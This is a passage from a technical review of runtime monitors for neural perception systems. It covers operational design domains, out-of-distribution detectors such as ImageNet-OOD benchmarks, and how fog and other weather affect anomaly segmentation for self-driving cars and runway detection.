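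LARD, a dataset made for runway detection, contains 12,212 synthetic training images from Google Earth Studio. Only 7,868 of them (64%) lay inside the stated ODD, even though the check covered just the landing cone. Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. If they had kept them, a monitor fitted to the training data would have learned to accept thousands of images from outside the domain. A carmaker that reuses a public driving dataset could easily have the same problem, and would notice only if the dataset recorded the conditions of each image.

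The monitors run in series, and the system uses the network's answer only if all three accept the image:

1. The ODD monitor applies fixed rules to the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from sensors such as GPS and an inertial unit. It doesn't look at the image. Because its rules are explicit, engineers can verify and certify it.
2. The OOD monitor is the four-property check on brightness, saturation, edges and entropy.
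3. The error monitor works like Outside-the-Box. It reads the values in the network's last layer before the output, and its boxes enclose only values that went with correct detections.

The ODD and OOD monitors come first because neither requires running the network. Unusually, Dario and colleagues classify every monitor that uses the network's internal values or outputs as an error monitor rather than a novelty monitor. This includes the softmax score and most other monitors that their inventors called OOD detectors. Strange internal values can come from a strange image or from the network mishandling an ordinary one, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases.

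### What the three monitors caught

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it. A match required an overlap of at least 0.7, stricter than the usual 0.5, so some of the errors are boxes in slightly the wrong place. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of flagged images on which the network was wrong.

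| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD and error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
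| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also discarded nearly a third of all images for no benefit. Dario and colleagues stress that the gains nearly add up, which suggests that the monitors complement one another. The separate gains sum to 0.127, and the combined gain is 0.097. Three monitors that caught errors independently would reach about 0.10, so these monitors do catch different errors, but they overlap about as much as independent monitors would.

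The last column gives the share of flagged images that the network got wrong. The network was wrong on 20% of all images, so a monitor that flagged images at random would score about 20%. The ODD monitor scored 22% and the OOD monitor 21%, both barely better than chance, and only the error monitor was clearly better.

For the ODD monitor, this means the network did about as well outside the landing cone as inside it. It was wrong on 22% of the images outside and just under 20% of those inside, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The cone's limits describe a realistic landing, not the angles at which the network starts to fail.

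Someone who holds the ODD view can fairly object that refusing to use the network outside the landing cone shouldn't be penalized, because the network was never specified to work there. But then the error rate inside the domain matters most, and there the network still failed on one image in five, while the ODD monitor by design raises no alarm.

A car's ODD might separate good and bad conditions better than the landing cone did. Segmentation networks do far worse at night than by day, so a monitor that enforced a daylight-only limit would presumably catch many errors. Whether an ODD monitor improves safety depends on where the limits are set, and manufacturers may set them for reasons unrelated to the network.

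In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. Position and attitude stayed the same, so the researchers tested only the OOD and error monitors. The table shows four of the fifteen cases.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | OOD monitor: safety gain | OOD monitor: availability cost | Error monitor: safety gain | Error monitor: availability cost |
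|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strong | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Brightness, strong | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Noise, strong | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The crude OOD monitor flagged every strongly brightened and every very noisy image, so it missed no errors on them. The error monitor did poorly on the same images. It flagged 13% of the very noisy ones, and the network was wrong on only about a third of those, although it was wrong on 82% of all the very noisy images. Flagging images at random would have worked much better. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor that relies on the network's internal values is disrupted by whatever disrupts the network. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the error monitor on the rest.

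Monitoring simple image properties can also miss changes that cause errors. Medium frosted blur raised the network's error rate from 20% to 39%, but the OOD monitor flagged 19% of those images, the same share as without corruption. The blur evidently left the four properties mostly within their usual ranges. Calculating a few numbers per image takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it detects only changes that affect those numbers.

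The fog result shows how much the assessment of a monitor depends on what it is supposed to flag. In strong fog, the OOD monitor flagged 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71% of them. Most of these alarms were false if the monitor should flag errors, but all of them were correct if it should enforce the ODD, because the fourth condition excludes fog. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. That defence is weaker for cars, which regularly drive in fog and rain. Even for aircraft, they conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

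### Whether a car can tell that it has left its domain

Under ISO 34503, the driving system or a human dispatcher must be able to compare the current conditions with the ODD. The system must also predict that it will leave the ODD early enough to respond. It can ask a person to take over, stop the car safely, or continue in a reduced mode, such as driving at 40 km/h in rain instead of the 70 km/h it would drive in the dry. The standard does not set requirements for the monitoring itself.

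The objection is that a car may be unable to sense that it has left its operational design domain (ODD). Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) formalise the problem in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. Let φ′ be the full ODD as people intend it and φ the incomplete version that engineers write down. Then φ′ implies φ, so any situation inside the full ODD also passes the incomplete one, but some situations pass φ and violate φ′. Suppose the makers intend "a motorway in daylight without black ice" but the monitor can check only "a motorway in daylight". It will then accept a car on a motorway in daylight even if there is black ice. In the extreme case φ is "true", and the monitor accepts everything. Cheng and colleagues add that even the written version may mention things that the system can't observe.

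In the runway experiment, the ODD monitor checked only one of the ODD's four conditions, the landing cone, because the dataset has no information on weather or lighting. Fog violates the stated ODD, but this monitor would have accepted every foggy image taken from inside the cone. The monitor that compared images with the training data did react to fog, although it had no rule excluding fog.

Checking from the image that nothing hides the runway is even harder, because it requires finding the runway, which is the network's own task. The same circularity arises for cars with lane markings, which ISO 34503 lists as clear, blurred, missing or temporary among the conditions that an ODD may specify. If the ODD requires visible markings and the network detects a lane where the paint has worn away, a monitor that relies on the network's output will classify the car as still inside its domain.

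Maps and satellite positioning answer part of the objection. The car can use them to determine which country it is in, what type of road it is on and whether it has left an approved area. They would flag the case of the Chinese sign before any camera recorded it, and also another of the review's cases, a car designed for American roads that its owner imports to Britain. But a map shows the road as it was at the last survey, so it can miss roadworks that moved overnight, and it doesn't show whether it is snowing.

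Weather services, thermometers and rain sensors can fill in some of the rest. ISO 34503 also requires whoever writes the ODD to define its conditions so that the system can detect whether it is still within them. A maker whose car can't detect black ice should therefore not write "no black ice". The maker could instead exclude air temperatures close to freezing, which a cheap thermometer can measure, but the car would then not drive on many cold, dry days when the road is safe.

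Timing also limits these measurements. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 280 metres during a ten-second handover, so a sensor that detects fog only when the car is in it warns too late. A weather report might warn earlier, but it describes a whole area, and the fog may fill only one dip in the road. Additional sensors help when they fail in different circumstances from the camera, but dense fog degrades lidar as well.

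Engineers can also train a monitor to recognise when the car has left its domain, using signs that the car can observe. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that treats the trained driving system as a black box and runs it in a simulator, where the specification can refer to events that the system can't observe. The method trains a decision tree on these runs to recognise when the system is outside its domain. It then searches for cases that the tree gets wrong and runs more simulations for each one it finds. In principle, such a tree could learn that a certain pattern of wheel slip and temperature goes with ice.

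Another method provides the early warning that the standard calls for. It predicts the current drive over a limited period and tests whether the drive will still satisfy the specification. Suppose the ODD requires visibility above 100 metres, and the predicted visibility for the next ten seconds never falls below 130 metres. If the predictions were at most 20 metres too high in 95% of earlier test drives, visibility should stay above 110 metres with a probability of about 95%.

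Both methods depend on conditions that somebody has already simulated or recorded. The 95% holds only if the current drive resembles the earlier ones, which is least certain when the car meets something new. The black-box method also changes what the ODD means, because it treats the trained system as if it contained the specification, so the system's behaviour defines the domain. The domain then comes close to the model scope and is no longer a promise that the makers gave in advance.

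According to Cheng and colleagues, the ODD of a complex autonomous system is often only implicit in the data that engineers collected for it. A monitor for such a domain can compare inputs only with the training data, so the ODD view becomes the view that the monitor should flag any departure from those data.

A car will probably need an image-based detector to cover the conditions that maps and weather sensors miss. If the ODD excludes snow, an alarm from that detector could mean that the car has left its ODD because of snow, or that a mattress is lying on a street within the ODD. A single novelty score doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

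## Whether detectors can tell a new object from a new appearance

A monitor that flags only new kinds of object needs a detector that responds to a mattress and ignores snow. When Yang and colleagues proposed the full-spectrum test, they concluded that most existing detectors relied on changes in appearance, although they were designed to find new classes. Ordinary tests can hide this because they usually take the new classes from a different collection of photographs, such as Places when the known classes come from ImageNet.

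A fairer test needs images that contain new objects but otherwise look like the training images. Such images are hard to find because someone has to check that the objects are new and that nothing else has changed.

### New classes that look like the training images

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built such a collection, *ImageNet-OOD*, for image classifiers trained on the usual thousand ImageNet classes. It holds 31,807 photographs of 637 new classes, including fried eggs and capacitors.

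To avoid a change of source, they took the new classes from the larger ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes. The thousand training classes are a subset of it, and its makers gathered all the images in the same way. The harder problem was overlap between classes, as when an older test set counted "pastry dough" as new although "dough" was a training class. The larger collection arranges its classes in a tree from general to specific, which the team used to remove overlaps in four steps:

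1. They removed the training classes and every class above or below one of them in the tree. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream, a training class.
2. They removed all living things, because the tree misses some of the overlaps among them. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, for instance, but the tree doesn't connect the two.
3. They widened each training class to the broadest category that still separated it from the others, and treated everything in that category as known.
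4. They looked at photographs from the remaining classes and dropped those that people can't tell from a training class. A viola looks like a violin, and nearly every picture of an Aqualung, a breathing device, shows a scuba diver.

Comparing all 5,074 candidate classes with all 1,000 training classes would have taken more than five million comparisons. The team therefore compared only classes with the same parent in the tree, such as microwaves and coffee makers, which left 13,831 pairs. This may have missed a few overlaps between distant branches. Selecting the classes took 20 hours, and a final check of the images took another six.

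### What nine detectors responded to

The team ran nine detectors on 13 networks, and the table gives the average AUROC. In the first two columns of figures, the detector has to separate new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The new classes in the first column come from OpenImage-O, an older test set with a different source, and those in the second come from ImageNet-OOD. In the last three columns, the detector has to flag the ImageNet-OOD classes while accepting known classes whose appearance has changed.

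| Detector | OpenImage-O, ordinary photographs | ImageNet-OOD, ordinary photographs | ImageNet-OOD, corrupted photographs | ImageNet-OOD, artistic renditions | ImageNet-OOD, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.554 | 0.363 | 0.380 |
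| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.515 | 0.462 | 0.418 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.369 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

Newer detectors beat the old softmax score by up to 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but by at most 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. Among the images on which they disagreed most with softmax, ViM tended to flag pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B tended to flag pictures that contain text. OpenImage-O has more pictures unlike ImageNet's, so some of the apparent progress in finding new objects was probably greater sensitivity to the kind of picture.

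On sketches and artistic renditions, every detector scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. KNN, which measures the distance to the most similar training images, gave a random sketch of a known class a higher novelty score than a random photograph of a new class about three-quarters of the time.

A sketch differs from a photograph far more than a snowy street differs from a dry one, so the results in these columns overstate the problem for a car. The corrupted photographs, altered by blur, noise, contrast changes and the like, are closer to the effects of bad weather and a bad camera. The softmax score reached 0.555 on these photographs, barely better than guessing.

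As in the full-spectrum test, some of the flags on altered images may be correct warnings. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore did a second count, using only the images the network labelled correctly. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 75% of the new-class images, then measured how many of the correctly labelled images it also flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Artistic renditions |
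|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18% | 54% | 42% |
| Energy | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ViM | 22% | 85% | 69% |
| KNN | 58% | 92% | 83% |

If these rates held in a car, even the softmax monitor would discard more than half of the network's correct answers in bad conditions and still miss one new object in four.

Energy, ViM and ReAct flagged artistic renditions of known classes more readily than photographs of new ones, even when the two were equally far from the training data. For softmax, the difference was not statistically significant. The team measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet photograph, using features from a separate network not trained on ImageNet.

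A photograph of an ostrich illustrates the effect and fits the averages, though one picture is weak evidence. A network recognised the bird with almost 100% confidence, and all four detectors rated the picture as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence, but the detectors rated the picture as less familiar. It now ranked ahead of 95% of the new-class images with the softmax score, 84% with Energy, and about 61% with ViM and ReAct.

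The team also ran seven detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so no image should be more familiar than another, and every AUROC should be near 0.5. The AUROCs were near 0.5 for the ImageNet-OOD photographs, but the detectors rated blurry images as novel, and noisy images and artistic renditions as familiar. Part of the response to style therefore comes from how the network and the score are built rather than from training. Training does change the response, though, since renditions looked novel in a trained network.

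The results change if the task is to find the network's errors. When the team counted every wrong answer as something to flag, including every image of a new class, softmax came first in all five comparisons. On ImageNet-OOD with ordinary photographs, it scored 0.869 and the next-best detector scored 0.848.

Max-Logit was slightly better than softmax at finding new classes because it better separated them from known objects that the network had mislabelled, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.55 for softmax. It was no better at separating new classes from correctly labelled images. If a monitor should flag only new kinds of object, this is a small improvement, since a cyclist is a known class even when mislabelled. If it should flag errors, Max-Logit is worse, because it scores the network's mistakes as more familiar.

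### How style gets into the score

A typical classifier turns an image into a list of features, f, and computes a raw output for each class i by multiplying f with that class's list of weights, wᵢ:

wᵢ · f = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖f‖ cos φᵢ

Here ‖f‖ is the norm, or overall size, of the features, and φᵢ is the angle between the features and the weights. Roughly, the norm reflects how strongly the network responds to the image, and the angle reflects which class the response points to.

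Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network knows only cars and bicycles. A car in the sun produces raw outputs of 10 for "car" and 2 for "bicycle". In fog, every feature is half as strong, so the outputs are 5 and 1. The softmax confidence falls only from 0.9997 to 0.98, because "car" is still far ahead. The energy score, log(e^a + e^b) for outputs a and b, drops from 10.0 to 5.0. A mattress produces outputs of 5 and 4.5, which give a softmax confidence of 0.62 and an energy score of 5.5. Softmax therefore ranks the mattress as more novel than the foggy car, but the energy score ranks the foggy car as more novel.

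Distance-based detectors have a related problem because they measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and either a new object or a new style can increase that distance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tried keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated known from new images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector, which measures the distance to the nearest class centre, by more than ten points on average. But they needed the new images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other sets of novel images. A designer who doesn't know what will appear on the road therefore can't choose them in advance.

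Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tried to use norm and angle to separate the two shifts. They started with the KL divergence between the network's prediction and a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, so here it is large when the network is confident. They bounded it by an expression with two parts, one that depends on the norm of the features and should track changes in appearance, and another that depends on the angle and should track new classes, which they call concept shift.

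Tian and colleagues also built a detector, Geometric ODIN, that adjusts the norm and the angle separately for each image to make both more sensitive to change. They report better detection than earlier methods, but acknowledge that this isn't the same as telling the shifts apart. In images, they write, both shifts almost always happen together, because noise also makes it less clear which class an image belongs to. Both parts of the score can then rise or fall at once.

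The ImageNet-OOD results support this caution. Max-Cosine uses only the angle of the features, so it would ignore style if style affected only their norm. It was the best of nine detectors at separating new classes from ordinary photographs, but it scored 0.380 when it had to accept sketches. A sketch evidently changes the angle of the features as well as their norm.

Another approach is to look for changes in appearance before a classifier processes the image. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) split each image into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blurring removes. Their detector, a normalizing flow, learns which fine detail usually goes with which blurred image. They define a semantic shift as a change in the blurred images, and a covariate shift as a change in the detail that accompanies them.

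This definition suits camera noise but fits road scenes less well. Fog and snow change the broad areas of light and dark that remain after blurring, while a small obstacle far ahead may be mostly fine detail. A monitor that applied this definition could classify the snow as a new object and the obstacle as a camera fault.

### Where a new class begins

Whether a shift is semantic or covariate depends on the class list, as with the rickshaw, but it can be unclear even when the list is fixed. Suppose a network is trained on only two classes, "dog" and "vehicle", and is then given an image of a cat. The cat is a new class according to the list. But the network may have learned only to tell animals from vehicles, since training required nothing more, and in that case the cat is just an odd-looking animal. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this a semantically grounded covariate shift, and widened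 the training classes to keep such cases out of ImageNet-OOD.

A carmaker can't remove ambiguous objects from the road. If the class list includes "bicycle", a cargo bike with a large box at the front is probably an unusual bicycle, but a labeller could reasonably disagree. A mobility scooter is even harder to classify. It has a motor and a seat like a motorcycle, but it moves at walking pace and often uses the pavement, so a car that treats it as a motorcycle may badly misjudge what it will do next.

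Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, argue that what counts as a semantic shift should depend on what the training classes taught the network to distinguish. They first prove a result for a simplified classifier:

1. Each class forms a round cloud of points in feature space. Let μᵢ be the centre of the cloud for class i.
2. The differences between the centres of the known classes, such as μ₁ − μ₂, define a set of directions that Long and colleagues call the semantic space. All remaining directions make up the covariate space.
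3. The known classes all have the same average position in the covariate space, so that position doesn't help the classifier to tell them apart. Training therefore drives its weights in those directions to zero.
4. If a new class differs from a known one only in the covariate space, the classifier produces the same distribution of outputs for both. No score calculated from those outputs can then separate them.

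Suppose a network computes two features, how enclosed a vehicle is and how large its front box is. Cars are at (4, 0) and bicycles at (0, 0). They differ only in the first feature, which is therefore the semantic space, and the network ignores the second when classifying. A cargo bike at (0, 3) gets the same output as a bicycle. A mobility scooter at (2, 3) is halfway between the known classes on the first feature, so a detector has a chance of flagging it. Long and colleagues call a case tractable if the new class is at least a chosen distance from every known class within the semantic space.

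The proof assumes a linear classifier, balanced classes and equally round clouds, so they also tested the idea on photographs of dogs. They trained one network on 100 breeds as separate classes. For a second network, they merged those breeds into a single class, "dog", and added 99 classes of other things. They then tested how well ten detectors could separate 26 unfamiliar breeds from the familiar ones. With the first network, nine of the ten scored between 0.71 and 0.75. With the second, all ten scored between 0.48 and 0.52, although the network had trained on photographs of the same 100 breeds. Most detectors scored about 0.8 with the second network on new objects that weren't dogs, so it wasn't poor in general.

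This is strong evidence that the class list limits what a detector can find. It also suggests that a carmaker that wants an alarm for unusual two-wheelers could train its network on several kinds of bicycle as separate classes, then merge the labels for the rest of the system. The experiment doesn't show that this approach works on street scenes, where the network also has to find the objects.

In this theory, the covariate space is whatever the classifier ignores, so a change that a person would call one of appearance can still fall in the semantic space. For example, fog moves a car within the semantic space if it makes the car's features less like those of other cars. The argument therefore doesn't show that detectors ignore changes in appearance, and real detectors react strongly to sketches. The definition predicts what a detector can notice, but it doesn't distinguish a new object,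 such as a mattress, from a new appearance, such as snow.

### Grading novelty by degree

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the line between a new object and a new appearance needs to be sharp. It compares the problem to asking how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it is no longer a heap. A standard test might count an "African bush elephant" as new because the training class is "African elephant".

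They used CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to grade images by degree of shift. CLIP represents captions and pictures in the same feature space, and captions are easy to edit, so the researchers wrote captions that differed only in the object or only in the style. From these they learned a rotation of the feature space that put the object in one half of the coordinates and the style in the other. They applied the same rotation to photographs and measured how far each one was from its nearest ImageNet training image in object and in style. They graded each shift on eight levels, which gave 64 groups of images.

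Their results look more favorable to detectors than those from ImageNet-OOD. Most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the smallest change of object and the largest, while a change of style made much less difference. GradNorm was an exception because its score hardly depended on the object, which fits its poor results on inserted objects in the driving tests by Keser and colleagues.

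The two studies measured different things, however. Long and colleagues graded only images with labels outside the training classes, so they found that a very different object is easier to detect than a slightly different one. They didn't test how often a detector wrongly flags a known object in a new style. Their photographs also varied little in style. When they generated images in stronger styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors flagged the more heavily stylised images more easily, apparently because of the style itself. A detector's ranking can also depend heavily on the test. KNN responded most strongly to changes of object in Long and colleagues' study, but had the lowest score on ImageNet-OOD.

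### Larger networks and richer scores

These results from 2024 mostly concern ordinary classifiers, and larger networks trained on more data have improved detection since. Li and colleagues examined how far that improvement could go. They trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features of both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD photographs, with the correct answers provided, and tested it on other images from the same two sets. Even with this help, which a real detector never gets, and with features from the largest DINOv2 model, trained on a vast collection of internet images, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95.

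Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible oracle might find a pattern that a linear one can't. The more important finding for a car is that the best real detectors stayed well below the oracle at every network size. Large networks evidently represent much of the difference between known and new objects, but the detectors don't pick out the part of the representation that contains it.

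Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure, a common remedy, can do harm. In this method, engineers show the network examples of unknown objects during training and teach it to be uncertain about them. With a small image classifier, this improved the detection of new classes in most tests, but it cut accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%. A driving network with the same trade-off would be better at detecting a mattress but worse at recognizing known objects in bad weather. Both abilities improved in the street-scene experiments by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that the conflict depends on the training examples.

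Adding an "anything else" class worked only when its training examples resembled the unknown objects that the network met later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It rejected bottles and cans but did poorly on hamsters, which are more like porcupines. Li and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a case where the unknown object is different each time.

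*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces the single score with many. The paper proves that, for almost any single score, there are different kinds of novelty that produce exactly the same distribution of values, though a score may still separate two particular kinds. Its method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. DISC adds several amounts of noise to an image, has the model clean up each noisy version, and compares the results with the noisy versions on pixels, structure, texture and overall look. A small classifier then predicts the type of shift from the resulting list of numbers.

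With ImageNet as the normal data, this classifier identified the type correctly 62% of the time, compared with 34% for a classifier that used the combined scores of ten standard detectors. With the small images of CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the two classifiers were almost equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%, so the benefit in that case came from combining several scores rather than from the diffusion model.

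A car could use such a label to choose its response, but the experiment only partly tests whether DISC can distinguish a mattress from snow. Each type was a single dataset, and one contained handwritten digits, which are easy to distinguish from photographs without recognizing what either shows. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of each type, so it has no label for a type missing from those examples. DISC must also run the diffusion model several times per image, which may be too slow for a moving car.

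The rotation that Long and colleagues found suggests that vision-language models such as CLIP keep object and style at least partly separate, so a monitor could use only the half that describes the object. Long and colleagues used the rotation to grade test images, not to raise alarms. A monitor built on it would also depend on how CLIP separates object from style, which may not match a carmaker's class list.

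### A test that could settle the question

A convincing test would show the same streets in sun, rain, snow and darkness, each with and without a real unknown object. ImageNet-FS-X already matches the styles of known and new classes in this way for image classification. Before the test, researchers would choose the detector and its threshold using only sunny images of known objects, and agree on which objects are new. They would report doubtful cases, such as cargo bikes, separately.

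If the detector flagged nearly all unknown objects in every kind of weather, and very few of the known objects that the network labelled correctly, it would do what the first view requires. The false alarm rate per object has to be very low because a street scene contains many objects. If each frame contains 30 known objects and the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, about a quarter of frames will contain at least one false alarm.

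A failure would be harder to interpret, because another detector might succeed. Researchers could train an oracle like the one used by Li and colleagues on sunny scenes, with objects labeled as known or unknown, and then test it in snow. If it still worked, the features would contain a difference between known and unknown objects that survives the change of weather, and researchers would still need to find that difference without labels. If the oracle failed in snow with every good set of features, designers would have little reason to expect an ordinary detector to succeed there.

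## What driving tests show about missed hazards and false alarms

Image classification tests suggest that a novelty detector on the road would flag an ordinary street because fog or a foreign city makes it look unfamiliar, and would miss a small obstacle on a familiar street because nearly everything in the frame looks normal. But these tests could overstate false alarms, since a sketch differs more from a photograph than a wet road does from a dry one. They could also understate misses, since the new object usually fills the picture.

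Driving tests mostly use semantic segmentation. The usual error rate is again the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is set to detect 95% of anomalous pixels.

### The same obstacles in fog

In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) simulated a change of weather in 30 street scenes from Fishyscapes, which are Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from other photographs. They applied synthetic fog, a colour shift and blur to each image, each with a probability of one half, and left the scenes otherwise unchanged. Six detectors, using networks trained on Cityscapes, scored both the original and altered versions.

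| Detector | Average precision, original | Average precision, altered | Error rate, original | Error rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 19% | 11% | 24% | 100% |
| Entropy | 27% | 14% | 23% | 100% |
| Max-Logit | 39% | 24% | 18% | 90% |
| Energy | 42% | 22% | 18% | 90% |
| Meta-OOD | 73% | 52% | 14% | 100% |
| PEBAL | 92% | 57% | 1.5% | 97% |

PEBAL and Meta-OOD train on images with pasted objects. They were the best two detectors on the original scenes, but this training didn't prevent their performance from dropping after the change. PEBAL's AUROC fell from 0.996, the highest of the six, to 0.68, the lowest.

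Fog caused nearly all of the drop in PEBAL's average precision. When Gao, Yan and He applied the effects separately, it was 89% with blur and 82% with the colour shift, but only 1.6% with fog. Anomalies make up about 2% of the labelled pixels in the full benchmark, so a random ranking would have scored about the same as PEBAL did in fog.

Some of the alarms were justified, because the segmentation network also made more errors on the altered images. Its mIoU on the known classes fell from 88% to 59%. But it still labelled 72% of the pixels correctly in the average class, while PEBAL had to flag 97% of all normal pixels to find the objects. Many of these alarms were therefore false, even if a monitor should flag only the network's errors.

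### Adapting the network to each image

ATTA is a method for reducing such alarms during the drive without labels from the new conditions. It relies on the network's batch normalization layers, which subtract each feature's average over the training images and divide by its standard deviation. Fog shifts features across the whole image, so the training averages no longer fit.

In an invented example, a feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training images. A car in the sun produces a value of 4, which the layer rescales to 2. In fog, the average and standard deviation both drop to 0.5, and the car produces 1.5. The car still stands out from its surroundings as much as before, at two standard deviations above the average. But the layer still uses the training statistics, so it rescales the car's value to −0.5 and passes on a value that cars rarely produced in training.

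The method processes each image in five steps:

1. It measures how far the image's own feature averages and standard deviations differ from those of the training images, using the KL divergence in every normalization layer. It adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p that the conditions are unfamiliar.
2. It replaces each layer's average with a blend, p · (image average) + (1 − p) · (training average), and blends the variances in the same way.
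3. It scores every pixel with the rescaled features and fits two bell-shaped clusters to the scores. It treats the cluster with the higher scores as unknown objects, and gives each pixel a probability of being unknown.
4. It takes pixels below 0.3 as known and those above 0.6 as unknown, and ignores the rest. It then adjusts the network's final layers once, to make the network more confident about these pixels. Unknown pixels get extra weight because there are usually few of them.
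5. It scores the image again and restores the original network before the next image.

If p is 0.9 for the foggy image in the example, the blended average is 0.65 and the blended standard deviation is 0.57. The car's value becomes 1.5, much closer to its value of 2 in the sun.

On the altered scenes, the method cut PEBAL's error rate from 97% to 2.9% and raised the network's mIoU from 59% to 86%. A cruder method, which always uses the image's own averages, cut the error rate to 4.3%. PEBAL's errors in fog therefore came largely from the rescaling of the features. The network could still distinguish the objects from the street once the features were back in their usual range.

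The cruder method increases errors when conditions haven't changed. On the Fishyscapes selection of Lost and Found images, taken with a camera set-up like that of Cityscapes, it raised PEBAL's error rate from 4.8% to 29%. With ATTA the rate was 4.5%, because ATTA mostly keeps the training averages when an image resembles the training images. Like the second network for night driving, ATTA depends on first detecting that conditions have changed.

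The results on the altered scenes overstate how well the method works, because Gao, Yan and He chose its settings on those scenes. They kept the same settings for real photographs, where the gains were smaller. PEBAL's error rate fell from 45% to 34% on RoadAnomaly and from 41% to 32% on the anomaly images of SegmentMeIfYouCan. At those rates, a monitor would still flag about a third of a normal street, which makes it unusable.

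On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle images, which include unfamiliar road surfaces, lighting and weather, adding ATTA to PEBAL cut the false-positive rate from 12.7% to 2.8%. Because obstacles cover so few pixels in these images, PEBAL flagged more than 40 normal pixels for every obstacle pixel it found without ATTA, and about ten with it. The 2024 method that trains on new objects and new weather together has a false-positive rate of 0.26% on the same benchmark, or about one normal pixel flagged for every obstacle pixel found. That method looks like the better remedy if engineers can retrain the network.

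Adaptation also increased the processing time for a full-size image from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds on an older graphics card, or to 1.5 seconds when the system didn't repeat the check for unfamiliar conditions. Skipping the repeat check is reasonable on a road because the weather rarely changes between frames. A possible weakness is that the third step always fits two clusters, even though most frames of a real drive contain no unknown object. In those frames, the method could train the network to treat the strangest part of an ordinary street as an obstacle.

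### Real photographs of bad weather

Synthetic fog only roughly resembles real fog. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* introduced ComsAmy in 2025, a benchmark of 468 photographs from the internet with 48 kinds of unknown object. Of these photographs, 250 show clear weather and 218 show rain, night, frost, fog, blizzards or sandstorms.

Mask2Anomaly, one of the strongest detectors on earlier benchmarks, classifies whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. Its average precision was about 69% in clear weather and 47% in bad weather. RPL, which scores single pixels, dropped from 65% to 50% in average precision, and its error rate rose from 44% to 61%.

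Weather may not explain all of the drop, because the two groups of photographs show different objects in different places. The benchmark also mixes weather with landscape, since it includes deserts, grasslands and polar regions as well as city streets. In the foggy Fishyscapes scenes, by contrast, the objects and streets stayed the same.

Landscape seems to matter at least as much as weather. RPL's error rate is 3.7% on the Fishyscapes selection of Lost and Found images, which show German streets, but 44% on the clear-weather photographs in ComsAmy. Bad weather adds another 18 percentage points. Mask2Anomaly's error rate is around 60% in both kinds of weather, so it already flags most normal pixels in clear weather.

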